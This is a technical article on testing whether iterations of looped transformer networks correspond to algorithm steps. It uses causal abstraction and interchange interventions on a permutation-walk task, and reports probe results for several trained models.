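# Matching loop iterations to algorithm steps in causal analyses of looped networks

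## Looped networks and the claim that one iteration is one step

A looped network is a neural network that applies the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in as its input. Most current examples are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Each application of the whole block is called an iteration, or pass. Looping makes a network deeper without adding parameters. It also resembles an ordinary program loop, whose body runs once for each step of an algorithm. Much of the writing on looped networks treats iteration k as carrying out step k. Researchers test whether a particular trained network works this way by changing its internal state between iterations and checking how the answer changes.

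### The architecture

A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, a digit, a punctuation mark) into a vector. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. A result that one layer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

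An ordinary transformer stacks distinct layers and uses each of them once. In this literature such a network is "untied", because no two layers share weights. A looped network has one block of L layers and runs it T times. With x for the input, h(t) for the residual stream at all positions after iteration t, and F for the block, the update is

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x), for t = 1, …, T,

where h(0) holds the embedded input tokens. After the last iteration an output head turns h(T) into probabilities over tokens. The shorthand for such a network is L × T. The number T is its iteration budget and the product LT its effective depth, the count of layer evaluations in one run. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, compare a 4 × 8 network with an untied network of 32 layers. Both have effective depth 32, but the looped one has 3.22 million parameters and the untied one 25.72 million.

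Designs differ in how x enters the update. Some add the embedded input to the state again at every pass, which is called input injection. Others, including the networks of Sesodia and colleagues, supply it only once, as h(0), so later passes can use only the input information that the residual stream has retained. Many looped networks also add a learned vector τ(t), called an iteration embedding, to the state at the start of pass t. The block then receives h(t−1) + τ(t), so its computation can depend directly on the pass number.

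### A task with known intermediate results

Asking which step a network has reached makes sense only if the steps have known results, which natural text rarely provides. Sesodia and colleagues use a synthetic task with known intermediate results, which will serve as the running example. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, the edges of a cycle through 16 nodes. Each edge gives a node and its successor. A query then gives a start node s and a number of hops H, and the correct answer is the node H edges further along. If π is the permutation that sends each node to its successor, the node after h hops is z_h = π^h(s), and the answer is z_H.

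In the worked example, s = 3 and H = 4, and the walk visits 11, 6 and 2 before ending at 9. Following the edges one at a time is inherently serial because each lookup needs the result of the previous one. The analyst can compute 11, 6 and 2 from the prompt, but training never supplies them as targets for the intermediate states, because the loss compares only the output after the final iteration with the correct tokens.

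### An algorithm as a causal model

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers describe both in the same terms. Most use causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out in *Causal Abstraction*. In a causal model, each variable has a mechanism, which is a function that sets the variable's value from the values of others. For the running task, the variables are z_0 to z_4. The first mechanism sets z_0 to the start node, and each later one computes z_h = π(z_(h−1)). An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. For instance, setting z_2 to node 5 makes the algorithm output π(π(5)), whatever the start node was.

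The network is a causal model too, with the entries of the residual stream as variables and the layers as mechanisms. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matched interventions on the two have matching effects. So if part of the state after some iteration holds z_2, changing that part should change the network's output in the same way that changing z_2 changes the algorithm's output.

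Arbitrary values are a poor choice for such a test because they may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. An interchange intervention instead takes the new value from one run, the donor, and puts it into another, the receiver. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) call these runs source and base in *Interpretability at Scale*. Suppose the receiver starts at node 3 and the donor at node 0 on the same cycle, both with H = 4, and the donor's walk ends at 7. Putting the donor's z_2 into the receiver leaves two hops to go, so the algorithm outputs 7. In the network, the analyst copies the donor's state after iteration 2 into the receiver at the positions that produce the answer, then lets the remaining passes run. The result matches the prediction if the network outputs 7 rather than 9.

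Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted. Over n pairs of runs it equals

(1/n) · Σ 1[network's output after swap i = algorithm's output after swap i],

where the bracket counts 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues show why one needs a measure like this on top of task accuracy. They gave Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the task of deciding whether a price lies between two bounds, and wrote down four causal models that all solve the task perfectly. The two that check the price against one or both of the bounds reached an interchange accuracy at or above the model's own task accuracy of 0.85. The other two, one built on the distance from the midpoint and one on the interval as a single unit, peaked at around 0.72.

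In a looped network without input injection, replacing the entire state after iteration 2 turns the rest of the receiver's run into the donor's run, so the answer is 7 whatever algorithm the network uses. Sesodia and colleagues therefore replace the state only at the last position before the answer and at the answer's first digit, and leave the positions that hold the edges unchanged. Even then, an answer of 7 is weak evidence of when the network completes each hop. Both runs have the same edges and the same hop count, so the donor's state should lead to 7 whether it had completed one hop by iteration 2 or all four. A donor with different edges gives a more precise test. The predicted result is then the composed answer, the node reached by taking the donor's hops up to the swap and then the receiver's remaining hops. This node generally changes with the number of hops on each side.

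Two other tools take less work and need no swap. The first is a probe, a small classifier that the analyst trains to predict some quantity from the network's internal states. For the second hop of the example, a probe would receive the vector that a given layer produces at the position just before the answer, and its target would be 6. Sesodia and colleagues train one linear probe for each combination of layer and hop, subtract the accuracy of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, and count a hop as decodable at a layer if the difference is at least 0.5. The second tool is the output-head readout, or logit lens, in which the analyst stops the loop early and applies the network's own output head to the intermediate state. If the network makes one hop per iteration, stopping after iteration 2 should yield 6.

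Neither a probe nor the output head establishes that the network uses the information they read from it. Wu and colleagues class probing as an observational method, which is not guaranteed to be faithful to the causal mechanism. In a residual stream, for example, node 11 may remain readable for several passes after the walk has left it. The output head can also miss a node that the stream already holds, if the node is in a form that the head cannot decode until later passes convert it.

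### Where the one-step reading comes from

The idea that one iteration is one step is about as old as the looped transformer. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) applied one shared block repeatedly over depth and already called each pass a "step". Some of their models had a halting mechanism that let each token position stop after a different number of passes. On bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories, the average number of passes was 2.3 for tasks that require one supporting fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. They wrote that the chain of updates can be viewed as steps of multi-hop reasoning. The figures fit that view loosely at best. Each additional fact adds only about 0.75 of a pass, the standard deviations (0.8 to 2.2) are at least as large as the differences, and an average over positions does not show which pass handled which fact.

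In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) made the match between iterations and steps much more exact by setting the weights by hand. Their input sequence is divided into a scratchpad, a memory and a list of commands. The simplest version runs programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or negative. One pass through a block of nine layers copies the current command to the scratchpad, fetches the two numbers, subtracts, writes the result back and updates the program counter, a pointer to the next command. They also build a version that replaces subtraction with any function from a preset list, and prove that T passes through it run T instructions.

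Here one iteration is one step by design, because Giannou and colleagues made the block exactly as deep as one instruction requires. That depth depends on how the interpreter is built. *ALTA* (2024) describes another hand-programmed SUBLEQ interpreter that needs three layers per instruction, so a nine-layer block of that design could run three instructions in one pass.

The third source, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025), proves that a loop can simulate chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate tokens before its answer. For any transformer with L layers that writes m intermediate tokens, some looped transformer with only a constant number of extra layers produces the same output in m iterations, provided that m dummy tokens are appended to the input. Thought i, the i-th intermediate token, is in place after pass i. The construction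 counts the passes at every position. On pass i, the block leaves the first n + i − 1 positions unchanged, where n is the input length, so that earlier thoughts survive. Attention carries the latest output one position to the right, where it becomes the input for the next thought.

### What the proofs leave open

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't imply that training, which adjusts weights to lower a loss, will find them. Giannou and colleagues warn that their way of designing weights "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

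The theory does not single out one step per pass as the natural arrangement. Saunshi and colleagues also prove that a single looped layer can multiply n elements of a finite group in about log₂ n iterations. It can also solve p-hop induction, which requires jumping back p times through a sequence of letters, in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 iterations, or seven passes for 32 jumps. Doubling is one way to make such savings. On the running task, a network could first find the node two hops ahead of every node, by looking up the successor's successor, and then combine two of these double hops into four. The results for start node 3 would be 11 (which is just an edge in the prompt), then 6, then 9, and node 2 would never appear. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, generalise the point: a looped transformer can carry out a computation in a number of passes proportional to the computation's longest chain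 of dependencies, while chain of thought needs a number of tokens proportional to the total number of operations. The length of that chain depends on the algorithm, and the proofs do not determine which algorithm a trained network has learned.

A looped block applies the same function on every pass, but its input changes, so weight sharing does not guarantee that every pass performs the same step. In the hand-built computer of Giannou and colleagues, identical weights execute different commands on different passes because the program counter in the state has moved. Saunshi and colleagues prove a more general result: a one-layer block looped L times can reproduce any L-layer transformer with R distinct layers and bounded activations. The block needs R times as many attention heads and a feed-forward part roughly R times as large. A looped network can thus in principle run a different computation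 on each pass, as a compressed version of an untied stack. Sesodia and colleagues treat this possibility as the rival to the step-by-step hypothesis. A narrow block makes the imitation harder but does not rule it out.

The loss also allows different schedules if training scores only the output computed from h(T), because two networks with the same final outputs then receive the same loss, whatever their intermediate states. The table shows three invented schedules for the walk from 3 to 9 with eight passes, listing the node that the state at the answer position holds after each pass.

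| Schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop per pass, then idle | 11 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| One hop every two passes | 3 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Two hops in each of the last two passes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Training on many hop counts at once narrows the options somewhat. With a budget of eight iterations, the second schedule cannot finish a five-hop walk, so a network trained on longer walks must move faster on them. It could still take the four-hop walk at any of the three speeds. An analyst who looked for node 6 only after iteration 2 would find it in the first network and miss it in the other two, although all three answer correctly and two of them pass through every node of the walk.

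## How to state and test a correspondence between steps and iterations

To test a schedule like the three above, an analyst first writes it as a step assignment, which is a function a from the steps of an algorithm to the iterations of a network. If a(k) = t, the network's state first holds the result of step k after iteration t. For a serial algorithm, the function never decreases because each step needs the result of the one before. If the network makes one hop every two passes, a(1) to a(4) are 2, 4, 6 and 8. If it makes the whole walk in the last two passes, they are 7, 7, 8 and 8. The one-to-one assignment is a(k) = k.

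### Cells, feature maps and the swap condition

In the networks of Sesodia and colleagues, the state after one pass has 256 numbers at each of up to 200 token positions, so the analyst also has to specify which of these numbers hold a result and how to decode them. Geiger and colleagues call such a specification an alignment. For each variable of the algorithm, the analyst picks a set of network variables, called a cell, and a map from the cell's contents to the variable's values. Cells may not overlap, and network variables outside the cells go into a leftover group with no counterpart in the algorithm.

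The analyst unrolls the loop to tie a cell to an iteration. Each pass then has its own copy of the state, h(0) to h(T), and the mechanism of h(t) is the block F applied to h(t−1). A coordinate's values after pass 2 and pass 3 are separate variables, so an intervention can fix the first and let the network compute the second. Unrolling also turns the loop into a causal model without cycles, the only kind for which Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions.

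For the walk, write C_k for the cell of node z_k. It is a part of h(a(k)). Its feature map f_k turns the contents of C_k into a node, and since many different vectors can stand for the same node, f_k treats them as one value. In ordinary runs f_k(C_k) must equal z_k, which a probe can check. The swap condition goes further. Let r be the receiver's permutation, d the donor's, and s the donor's start node. The analyst puts the donor's contents of C_k into the receiver after iteration a(k) and lets the remaining passes run. The assignment holds only if

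output = r^(H−k)(d^k(s))

for every step k and every pair of runs, where r^m means m applications of r. The right-hand side is the composed answer.

A correct assignment can fail a test because of which cell is copied. When Sesodia and colleagues copied only the state at the last position before the answer, the answer's first digit changed, but the second digit of a two-digit answer changed to the donor's in under a tenth of cases. They therefore also copy the state at the first answer digit.

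The feature map needs less care because the analyst can derive it from the cell. As Geiger and colleagues explain, the map takes the cell's contents on a given input to the value that the algorithm computes on that input. If two inputs give the same contents but different values of z_k, the derivation fails and the abstraction does not hold for the chosen cell. Real-valued vectors rarely coincide exactly, so this condition seldom rules anything out in practice, and most of the evidence has to come from the swaps. The derived map is also undefined for contents that no input produces, which is another reason to take new values from donor runs.

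Strictly, causal abstraction requires the right intermediate states as well as the right output. After a swap at step k, the later cells should hold the nodes that the algorithm gives, starting with r(d^k(s)) in C_(k+1). Interchange accuracy compares only outputs, but the swapped run also produces the later states, so an analyst who already has probes can check them with little extra work.

An analyst can also swap several cells at once, each from a different donor. Suppose z_1 comes from donor A and z_3 from donor B. In a walk, z_3 alone determines everything that follows, so the output should be the same as if only z_3 had been swapped. If the output still depends on A, the network has a route from z_1 to the answer that bypasses z_3, and a chain of single hops does not correctly describe its computation.

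### A donor that follows a different rule

The condition is easy to compute in a small constructed case with 11 nodes, numbered 0 to 10. The receiver's permutation sends x to x + 1 and the donor's sends x to x + 3, both modulo 11. Because 11 is prime, each permutation visits all the nodes in a single cycle. Both runs start at 0 and make 4 hops. Without a swap, the receiver's answer is node 4 and the donor's is node 1 (12 modulo 11). The swap covers only the positions that produce the answer, and the network then continues to read edges from the receiver's prompt.

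If the donor had finished j hops at the time of the swap, the receiver gets node 3j and makes 4 − j hops of size 1. The output is

3j + (4 − j) = 4 + 2j (mod 11),

which is 4, 6, 8, 10 or 1 for j = 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. All five values differ, so the output reveals j. The analyst then compares j with the number of steps that the assignment places at or before the iteration of the swap.

The test is weaker when the donor shares the receiver's permutation. If both runs follow x + 1 and the donor starts at 5, the output is 5 + j + (4 − j) = 9 for every j. All step assignments therefore reach 100% interchange accuracy, even those that contradict one another. Sesodia and colleagues ran both versions, and their trained networks did far better when the permutation was shared.

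Shifts like x + 1 and x + 3 are convenient, but they commute, so donor hops followed by receiver hops lead to the same node as the reverse order. The output therefore shows how many hops followed the donor's rule, but not their order. Random cycles generally don't commute, so they test the order as well, but the composed answer may happen to equal the receiver's answer or the donor's. Sesodia and colleagues score only the cases where it equals neither, which leaves 1,721 to 1,780 out of 2,000, with a chance level of 1 in 16.

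An output of 1 in the constructed case also has two explanations. The donor may have finished all four hops, or the copied state may contain the donor's edges as well as its current node, so that the network finishes the donor's walk despite the receiver's prompt. A swap after iteration 0, before any hop is possible, can distinguish these explanations because the output is then 4 if the edges come from the receiver's prompt.

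### Steps that take several passes

The table covers an example network that is given eight iterations and makes one hop every two iterations. For each iteration, it shows the output after a swap at that iteration and the output that the one-to-one assignment predicts.

| Swap after pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops the donor has finished | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
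| Output | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| One-to-one prediction | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst who swaps after passes 2, 4, 6 and 8 gets the outputs 6, 8, 10 and 1. The one-to-one assignment predicts 8, 1, 1 and 1, so it gets only the last one right. That match isn't evidence for it, because a swap after the last pass gives the donor's answer under every assignment that lets the walk finish. The assignment a(k) = 2k predicts all four outputs correctly, so a low score for one-to-one is no reason to conclude that the network doesn't walk. The analyst can try other assignments, though with enough of them some will fit by chance.

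Computer scientists met the same mismatch of speeds when proving that a detailed program implements a simpler specification. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, study functions that map each state of the detailed system to a state of the simpler one, and detailed steps to simpler steps. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* notes that the detailed system may need computation steps that the simpler one does not. Refinement theory treats these as stuttering steps, which change the detailed state but not the simpler state it maps to.

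Ranzato and Tapparo (2009) state the rule precisely in *Computing Stuttering Simulations*. If the simple system moves from s to s′, the detailed system may take several steps to follow, as long as every state before the last still corresponds to s and the last corresponds to s′. For the slow walker, the state after pass 3 must still decode to the same node as the state after pass 2. The detailed system may take zero steps only if s and s′ have the same label. Here the label is the node, which changes with every hop, so stuttering covers a network that is slower than the algorithm but not one that is faster.

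Ranzato and Tapparo also cite a result about a standard temporal logic, a formal language for claims about sequences of states. Two systems that match up to stuttering satisfy the same formulas in this logic, as long as the formulas don't use the operator for "in the next state". Saying that the network holds node 6 one pass after node 11 requires that operator, but saying that it reaches node 6 before node 2 does not. The order in which results appear and the pass on which they appear are therefore separate findings, and anyone who proposes the one-to-one assignment is claiming both.

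Refinement theory deals with ordinary runs, and a swap in the middle of a hop can produce outputs that it doesn't cover. Suppose the first of the two passes finds the edge that leaves the current node, and the second fetches the node at the other end. Between the two passes, the state holds that edge's position in the prompt. Each prompt lists its edges in its own shuffled order, so the donor's position may hold a different edge in the receiver's prompt, and the output is then a node that no value of j predicts. The analyst can avoid this by putting the edge from a given node at the same position in both prompts.

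Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, use aligned prompts and separate the two halves of a hop inside the block. An attention head, one of several attention units working in parallel within a layer, has a pattern, which sets how much it reads from each position, and an output, which is what it has read. Suppose one run is at node C with the edge C → D, and a second is at A with the edges A → B and C → E. Copying the head's pattern from the first run into the second should make the head look up C among the second run's edges, changing the answer from B to E. Copying the head's output instead should carry over the node already found, giving D. In their graph-walk networks, each swap gave the predicted node in more than three quarters of cases.

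### Passes that contain several steps

With two iterations of two hops each, the assignment for the four-hop walk is a(1) = a(2) = 1 and a(3) = a(4) = 2. A swap after iteration 1 gives 8. The one-to-one assignment predicts 6 and has no iterations for steps 3 and 4.

The swap condition can also fail when one pass computes two steps. Suppose that the residual stream after pass 1 still contains z_1 alongside z_2, in separate directions. These nodes are 1 and 2 in the receiver, and 3 and 6 in the donor. An analyst who replaces only the part that holds z_1 changes it from 1 to 3. In the algorithm, setting z_1 to 3 leads to 6 after three more hops. The network still outputs 4, because the block has already used z_1 to compute z_2 and the remaining pass reads only z_2.

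In general, swapping a result has an effect only after the network computes it and before the network computes the next one. If a swap changes nothing, it may have come too late, or the cell may never have held the result. Leftover nodes are common enough for this ambiguity to matter. In the networks of Sesodia and colleagues, probes can decode a node for about two iterations after the walk has passed it. Copying the whole vector at a position avoids the null result, because it copies the latest node along with the older ones, but it tests only the latest node.

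A distributed interchange intervention, as Geiger and colleagues call it, replaces one direction of a vector and leaves the others unchanged. The analyst rotates the vector into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between the runs, and rotates back. The analyst must also search for a rotation that puts z_1 and z_2 in separate coordinates.

One way to deal with steps that share a pass is to look inside the block. If the analyst unrolls the network by layer instead of by pass, a four-layer block has four states per pass, and z_1 may appear after layer 2 of the first pass. The assignment then maps steps to layers, or to fractions of an iteration. A swap after layer 2 that gives 6 would show that the two hops happen one after the other.

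The other way is to remove z_1 from the algorithm by marginalization, Geiger and colleagues' term for deleting a variable and connecting its inputs directly to the variables that depended on it. Without z_1 and z_3, the walk has the mechanisms z_2 = r(r(z_0)) and z_4 = r(r(z_2)), and the assignment a(2) = 1, a(4) = 2 holds under every swap at the end of a pass. But the shorter algorithm is a weaker claim about the network, because it is equally true of a network that follows two edges in turn and one that makes a single lookup in a table of double hops. An analyst who keeps removing variables ends up with only the start node and the answer. Geiger and colleagues use such a two-variable chain to represent a network's behaviour without its internals, and every network that answers correctly satisfies it.

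They work through a longer example with bubble sort, an algorithm that passes over a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their detailed model has variables for the list after each pass, the outcome of each comparison, and the value that the current pass is carrying along the list. Removing the comparisons and the carried values leaves a model in which each pass turns one list directly into the next. This simpler model has the right level of detail for a network that does all the comparisons of a pass within one iteration.

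Geiger and colleagues then merge variables across passes, so that one variable holds the whole history of the first place in the list, another holds that of the second place, and so on. The merged model is cyclic because the histories have to fit together into a valid run. Finally, they replace each history with the value at which it settles. The resulting model relates an unsorted list to its sorted version. It has no pass numbers, so it describes fast and slow sorters equally well and implies no step assignment. Merging variables across passes therefore gives up the claim about timing, while removing variables within a pass only makes that claim coarser.

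### Whether every pass performs the same update

A step assignment gives each result a place. It doesn't require the network to store z_2 in the same way as z_1, or to get from z_1 to z_2 in the same way as from z_0 to z_1. Yet people who describe a loop as repeating one step of an algorithm usually mean both. Their claim needs a single feature map f for all iterations, with

f(F(h)) = r(f(h))

for every state h that occurs before the walk ends. Decoding the node and then following an edge must give the same result as running the block once and then decoding. If this holds and f(h(0)) is the start node, applying it k times shows that the state after iteration k holds z_k, which is the one-to-one assignment. For a network that needs m passes per hop, m applications of F take the place of one.

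The reverse implication does not hold, because an untied network with 32 layers can also satisfy a step assignment, with a different encoding at every stage and different weights for every hop.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stronger kind of causal abstraction than the usual one. It also pairs each mechanism of the algorithm with the part of the network that carries it out, and requires the two to agree after decoding. The equation above states that requirement for a single hop. For a repeated update, the same decoding and the same part of the network must also serve for all the hops. Lorenz and Tull leave to future work how often typical abstractions meet even the stronger requirement.

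A block with shared weights can compute different updates on different passes, because its input changes. Wu, Hu and Zhang trained a linear layer that altered only the state entering a frozen block. With it, they could make the next pass advance by one node or by two. So the feature map may have to include more than the current node. A natural candidate is the pair (v, n), where v is the node and n is the number of hops left. The update then sends (v, n) to (r(v), n − 1) while n is positive, and leaves (v, 0) unchanged.

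The last clause makes the finished walk a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged. Refinement theory covers this case with a condition that *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* calls preservation of quiescence. If the detailed system can repeat its current state forever, the simpler one must be allowed to do so too. The bare rule "follow the next edge" never allows the walk to stay at the same node on a cycle of 11 nodes. A network whose state stops changing once it reaches the answer therefore can't implement that rule alone, though it can implement the version with a counter.

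Swapping states across iterations tests whether the iterations share an update and where the network tracks when to stop. In the 11-node example, the network has a budget of four iterations and makes one hop per pass. The analyst takes the donor's state after pass 2, when it has reached node 6 with two hops left, and puts it into the receiver after pass 1, so three passes remain. If the copied state contains the number of hops left, the network makes two more hops and then idles, and the output is 8. If the network uses the iteration number to determine when to stop, it makes a hop on each of passes 2, 3 and 4, and the output is 9.

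An output of 8 or 9 supports a common encoding, because pass 2 has correctly used a state that normally enters pass 3. If the output is neither 8 nor 9 but swaps between equal iterations work, the network probably encodes the node differently from pass to pass. Its passes would still correspond to steps, but the network would not be repeating one update.

An output of 9 has several possible explanations. The iteration embedding may supply the pass number, or the count may be in a part of the state that the analyst did not copy. Since the budget here equals the number of hops, the network may also have no stopping rule and hop until the loop ends. A budget of six would exclude this last case, because such a network would overshoot even without a swap. Retraining without the iteration embedding removes it as a possible source of the pass number. When Sesodia and colleagues did this with their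 4 × 8 network, three of four seeds (training runs with different random starting points) still solved the task.

A finer test uses different hop counts in the two prompts to distinguish a network that stores the number of hops left from one that stores the number made and compares it with the count in its prompt. The two designs behave identically when both prompts require four hops. Suppose instead that the donor's prompt requires only three, and we again move its state from after pass 2 to after pass 1 of the receiver. If the network stores hops left, the moved state holds 1 and the output is 7. If it stores hops made, the moved state holds 2, which the network compares with the receiver's 4, and the output is 8. If the behavior depends on the iteration number, the output is again 9.

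Moving a state to a later pass distinguishes the two designs only if the run has spare passes. If the donor's state after pass 1 replaces the state after pass 2 of a four-pass run, only two passes remain for three hops. Both designs then give 5, because the walk runs out of passes before the stopping rule applies. With a budget of six passes and four hops in both prompts, the same swap gives 6 if the count is in the copied state and 5 if the model stops after pass 4.

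### Repeated squaring

Some algorithms for the same task don't take one hop per step. The doubling scheme mentioned earlier, known as repeated squaring, turns the permutation r into r^2, r^4 and r^8, so after three doublings, looking up the start node in r^8 gives the result of eight hops. For hop counts that aren't powers of two, it combines several of these maps, such as r^8, r^4 and r for 13 hops.

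A looped network could carry this out at the positions that hold the edges. Each node's entry initially contains its successor, and every pass replaces that entry with the entry of the node it points to. The saving resembles a result that Sesodia and colleagues cite, Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide whether two nodes of a graph are connected.

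In squaring, each iteration corresponds to one doubling. The map r^(2^k), which has one entry for every node, is in place after iteration k. Iterations can't be matched to single hops, because that would need a place for each of z_1 to z_8, and the start node's entry contains only z_1, z_2, z_4 and z_8 in turn. Looking inside the block doesn't help, because the network gets from z_2 to z_4 with one lookup in r^2. Removing the four missing nodes would give a shorter algorithm that fits the start node's entry, but it would omit the updates to all the other entries, on which the answer depends.

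Squaring can look like a walk under the output-head readout. Suppose again that there are 11 nodes, eight hops and three passes, that both runs start at 0, and that the answer position looks up the start node afresh after each doubling. Stopping the receiver after passes 1, 2 and 3 yields 2, 4 and 8, as if the network made two hops in each of the first two passes and four in the last. Copying the donor's state at the answer position into the receiver after pass 1 shows that the network is not walking this way. A walk with that schedule would combine two donor hops of size 3 with six receiver hops of size 1, reaching 12, which wraps around to node 1. The squaring network instead outputs 8, the receiver's own answer, because the next pass overwrites the copied node with a new lookup.

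The swap result alone would also fit a walk that idles for two passes and makes all eight hops in the third. Swapping the edge positions distinguishes this walk from the squaring network, but only if the swap crosses iterations. If the analyst copies the donor's edge positions after pass 1 into the receiver at the same point, both networks follow the donor's rule for eight hops and output 24, which is node 2. If the analyst instead copies the donor's edge positions after pass 2 into the receiver after pass 1, the idling walk outputs node 2 again, because the donor's edges are the same after both passes. The squaring network receives d^4 and doubles the exponent twice more, so it ends with d^16 and outputs 48, which is node 4.

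## Following a permutation: hops per iteration under three iteration budgets

The networks in the constructed cases follow their schedules by assumption. To see which schedule a network learns, Sesodia and colleagues trained looped models on the cycle task and looked for each node of the walk inside them. The three models they examine most closely each use 32 layer evaluations, split as 2 layers × 16 iterations, 4 × 8 and 8 × 4. The main test case is a walk of eight hops.

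### Training and probes

The task is a small version of DEPO, which Allen-Zhu defined in *Physics of Language Models* (2025) to measure how many steps a language model can take without writing them out. Sesodia and colleagues use cycles of 16 nodes, compared with up to 375 in Allen-Zhu's version, and train on every hop count from 1 to 15. Each prompt contains one edge list and five queries, which share a hop count but have independently drawn start nodes. Training lasts 100,000 steps. The first 7,000 contain only one-hop queries, and the maximum hop count then rises, reaching 15 at step 30,000.

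For any given prompt, the intermediate nodes of the walk are never targets, but the hop count varies between prompts. The node three hops from a start is an intermediate step in a longer walk and the correct answer to a three-hop query, so the network is trained to produce every kind of intermediate result as a final answer. Sesodia and colleagues note that ordinary language pretraining lacks this condition, and they do not claim that the same internal pattern would form without it.

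They trained five seeds of each model. A seed counts as solving the task if it reaches 80% accuracy at every hop count on the last query of each prompt. This measure is lenient because an earlier query may have had the same start node, and a network that only copies earlier answers would score about 36%. For the internal analysis they use accuracy on the first query instead. The two measures can differ a lot. One 4 × 8 seed solves the task when measured on the last query but answers only 65% of four-hop queries correctly when measured on the first.

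Sesodia and colleagues fit their probes on 4,000 prompts and score them on 1,000 others. Control probes trained on shuffled labels never exceed 19% accuracy, against a chance level of about 6%. In an untrained network, even the probes trained on correct labels stay within one percentage point of chance. A hop is decodable at a layer if the real probe's accuracy there is at least 50 percentage points above its control's, and the hop's onset is the first such layer. The probe is right on somewhat more than half of the queries at onset, so some walks may reach the node earlier and others later.

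### Eight hops with sixteen, eight and four iterations

The table gives the results for eight-hop queries. It includes only the eight seeds, out of 15, with at least 95% accuracy on these queries.

| Model | Seeds | Hops per iteration | Answer decodable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | 3 | About one in two seeds; hops 2 to 7 never decodable in the third | Iteration 12 (third seed: 10) |
| 4 × 8 | 3 | About one, except that the first hop takes about two iterations and two later hops share one | Iteration 8 |
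| 8 × 4 | 2 | Several | Iteration 4 |

In the 2 × 16 model, the walk advances about one hop per iteration, but that speed does not imply a one-to-one assignment of hops to iterations. The walk falls several iterations behind that assignment and finishes up to four iterations late. No further hop becomes decodable in the remaining iterations.

The 4 × 8 model comes closest to one hop per iteration, but it starts late. Sesodia and colleagues give the onsets for four-hop queries in all five seeds, which the table converts from layers to iterations.

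| Seed | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 43 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 44 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 45 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 46 (65% accuracy) | 2 | 3 | never | 8 |
| One-to-one | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Seeds 42 to 44 finish by iteration 4 or 5, with iterations to spare. Of the three invented schedules for a four-hop walk with eight passes, the closest match is the one that makes one hop per pass and then idles. Measured layer by layer, seed 42's hops have onsets at layers 8, 11, 15 and 16, so the last two share the fourth iteration but still happen one after the other.

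Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the iteration budget sets the number of hops per iteration. But in their comparison, a smaller budget always comes with a deeper block. Eight hops take up to 24 layers in the two regular 2 × 16 seeds and up to 32 in the other two models, or three to four layers per hop. The results would therefore be explained about as well if each hop took a fixed number of layers. Separating the two explanations requires changing the budget while keeping the block the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for products of group elements in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, and found that speed matched training length divided by budget.

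### Forward and backward routes

On a cycle of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward lead to the same node as four hops backward. Sesodia and colleagues limit most of their internal analysis to eight hops or fewer, where the backward route is never shorter. To find out which route a network follows when the backward one is shorter, they gave 12-hop queries to one seed of the 2 × 16 model and trained probes for the nodes on both routes.

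The network walks forward through the permutation. Probe selectivity (the probe's accuracy minus its control's) peaks between 0.92 and 0.96 for each of the 12 forward nodes, but at 0.29 for the three nodes between the start and the answer on the backward route. Selectivity peaks at iteration 4 for the second node and iteration 16 for the twelfth, an average of 1.2 iterations per hop. The first node is out of order, with its peak at iteration 7. The network uses its entire iteration budget to reach an answer that is only four steps away on the backward route. Ten-hop queries give the same pattern.

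The check covers one seed of one model, and the result may not carry over to smaller budgets. All five 4 × 8 seeds solve the task up to 15 hops by the 80% criterion, with only eight iterations. A forward walk at one hop per iteration would cover only eight hops. On longer queries, these networks must therefore either follow more than one hop per iteration or take the backward route, so a step assignment measured on four or eight hops may not hold for 12.

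### Correct answers without decodable middle hops

Seed 44, the irregular 2 × 16 seed, answers 99% of eight-hop queries correctly although hops 2 to 7 never reach the threshold. On four-hop queries, its selectivity peaks at 0.80 for the first hop, 0.33 and 0.30 for the middle two and 0.84 for the answer. In seed 42, which has the same architecture, all four peaks are at least 0.95.

The output head shows a similar pattern. When Sesodia and colleagues stop the four-hop run of seed 44 after iteration 13, the head assigns probability 0.28 to each of hop 2, hop 3 and the answer. It settles on the answer only after the last iteration, with probability 0.91. In seed 42, it outputs hop 2, hop 3 and the answer in turn.

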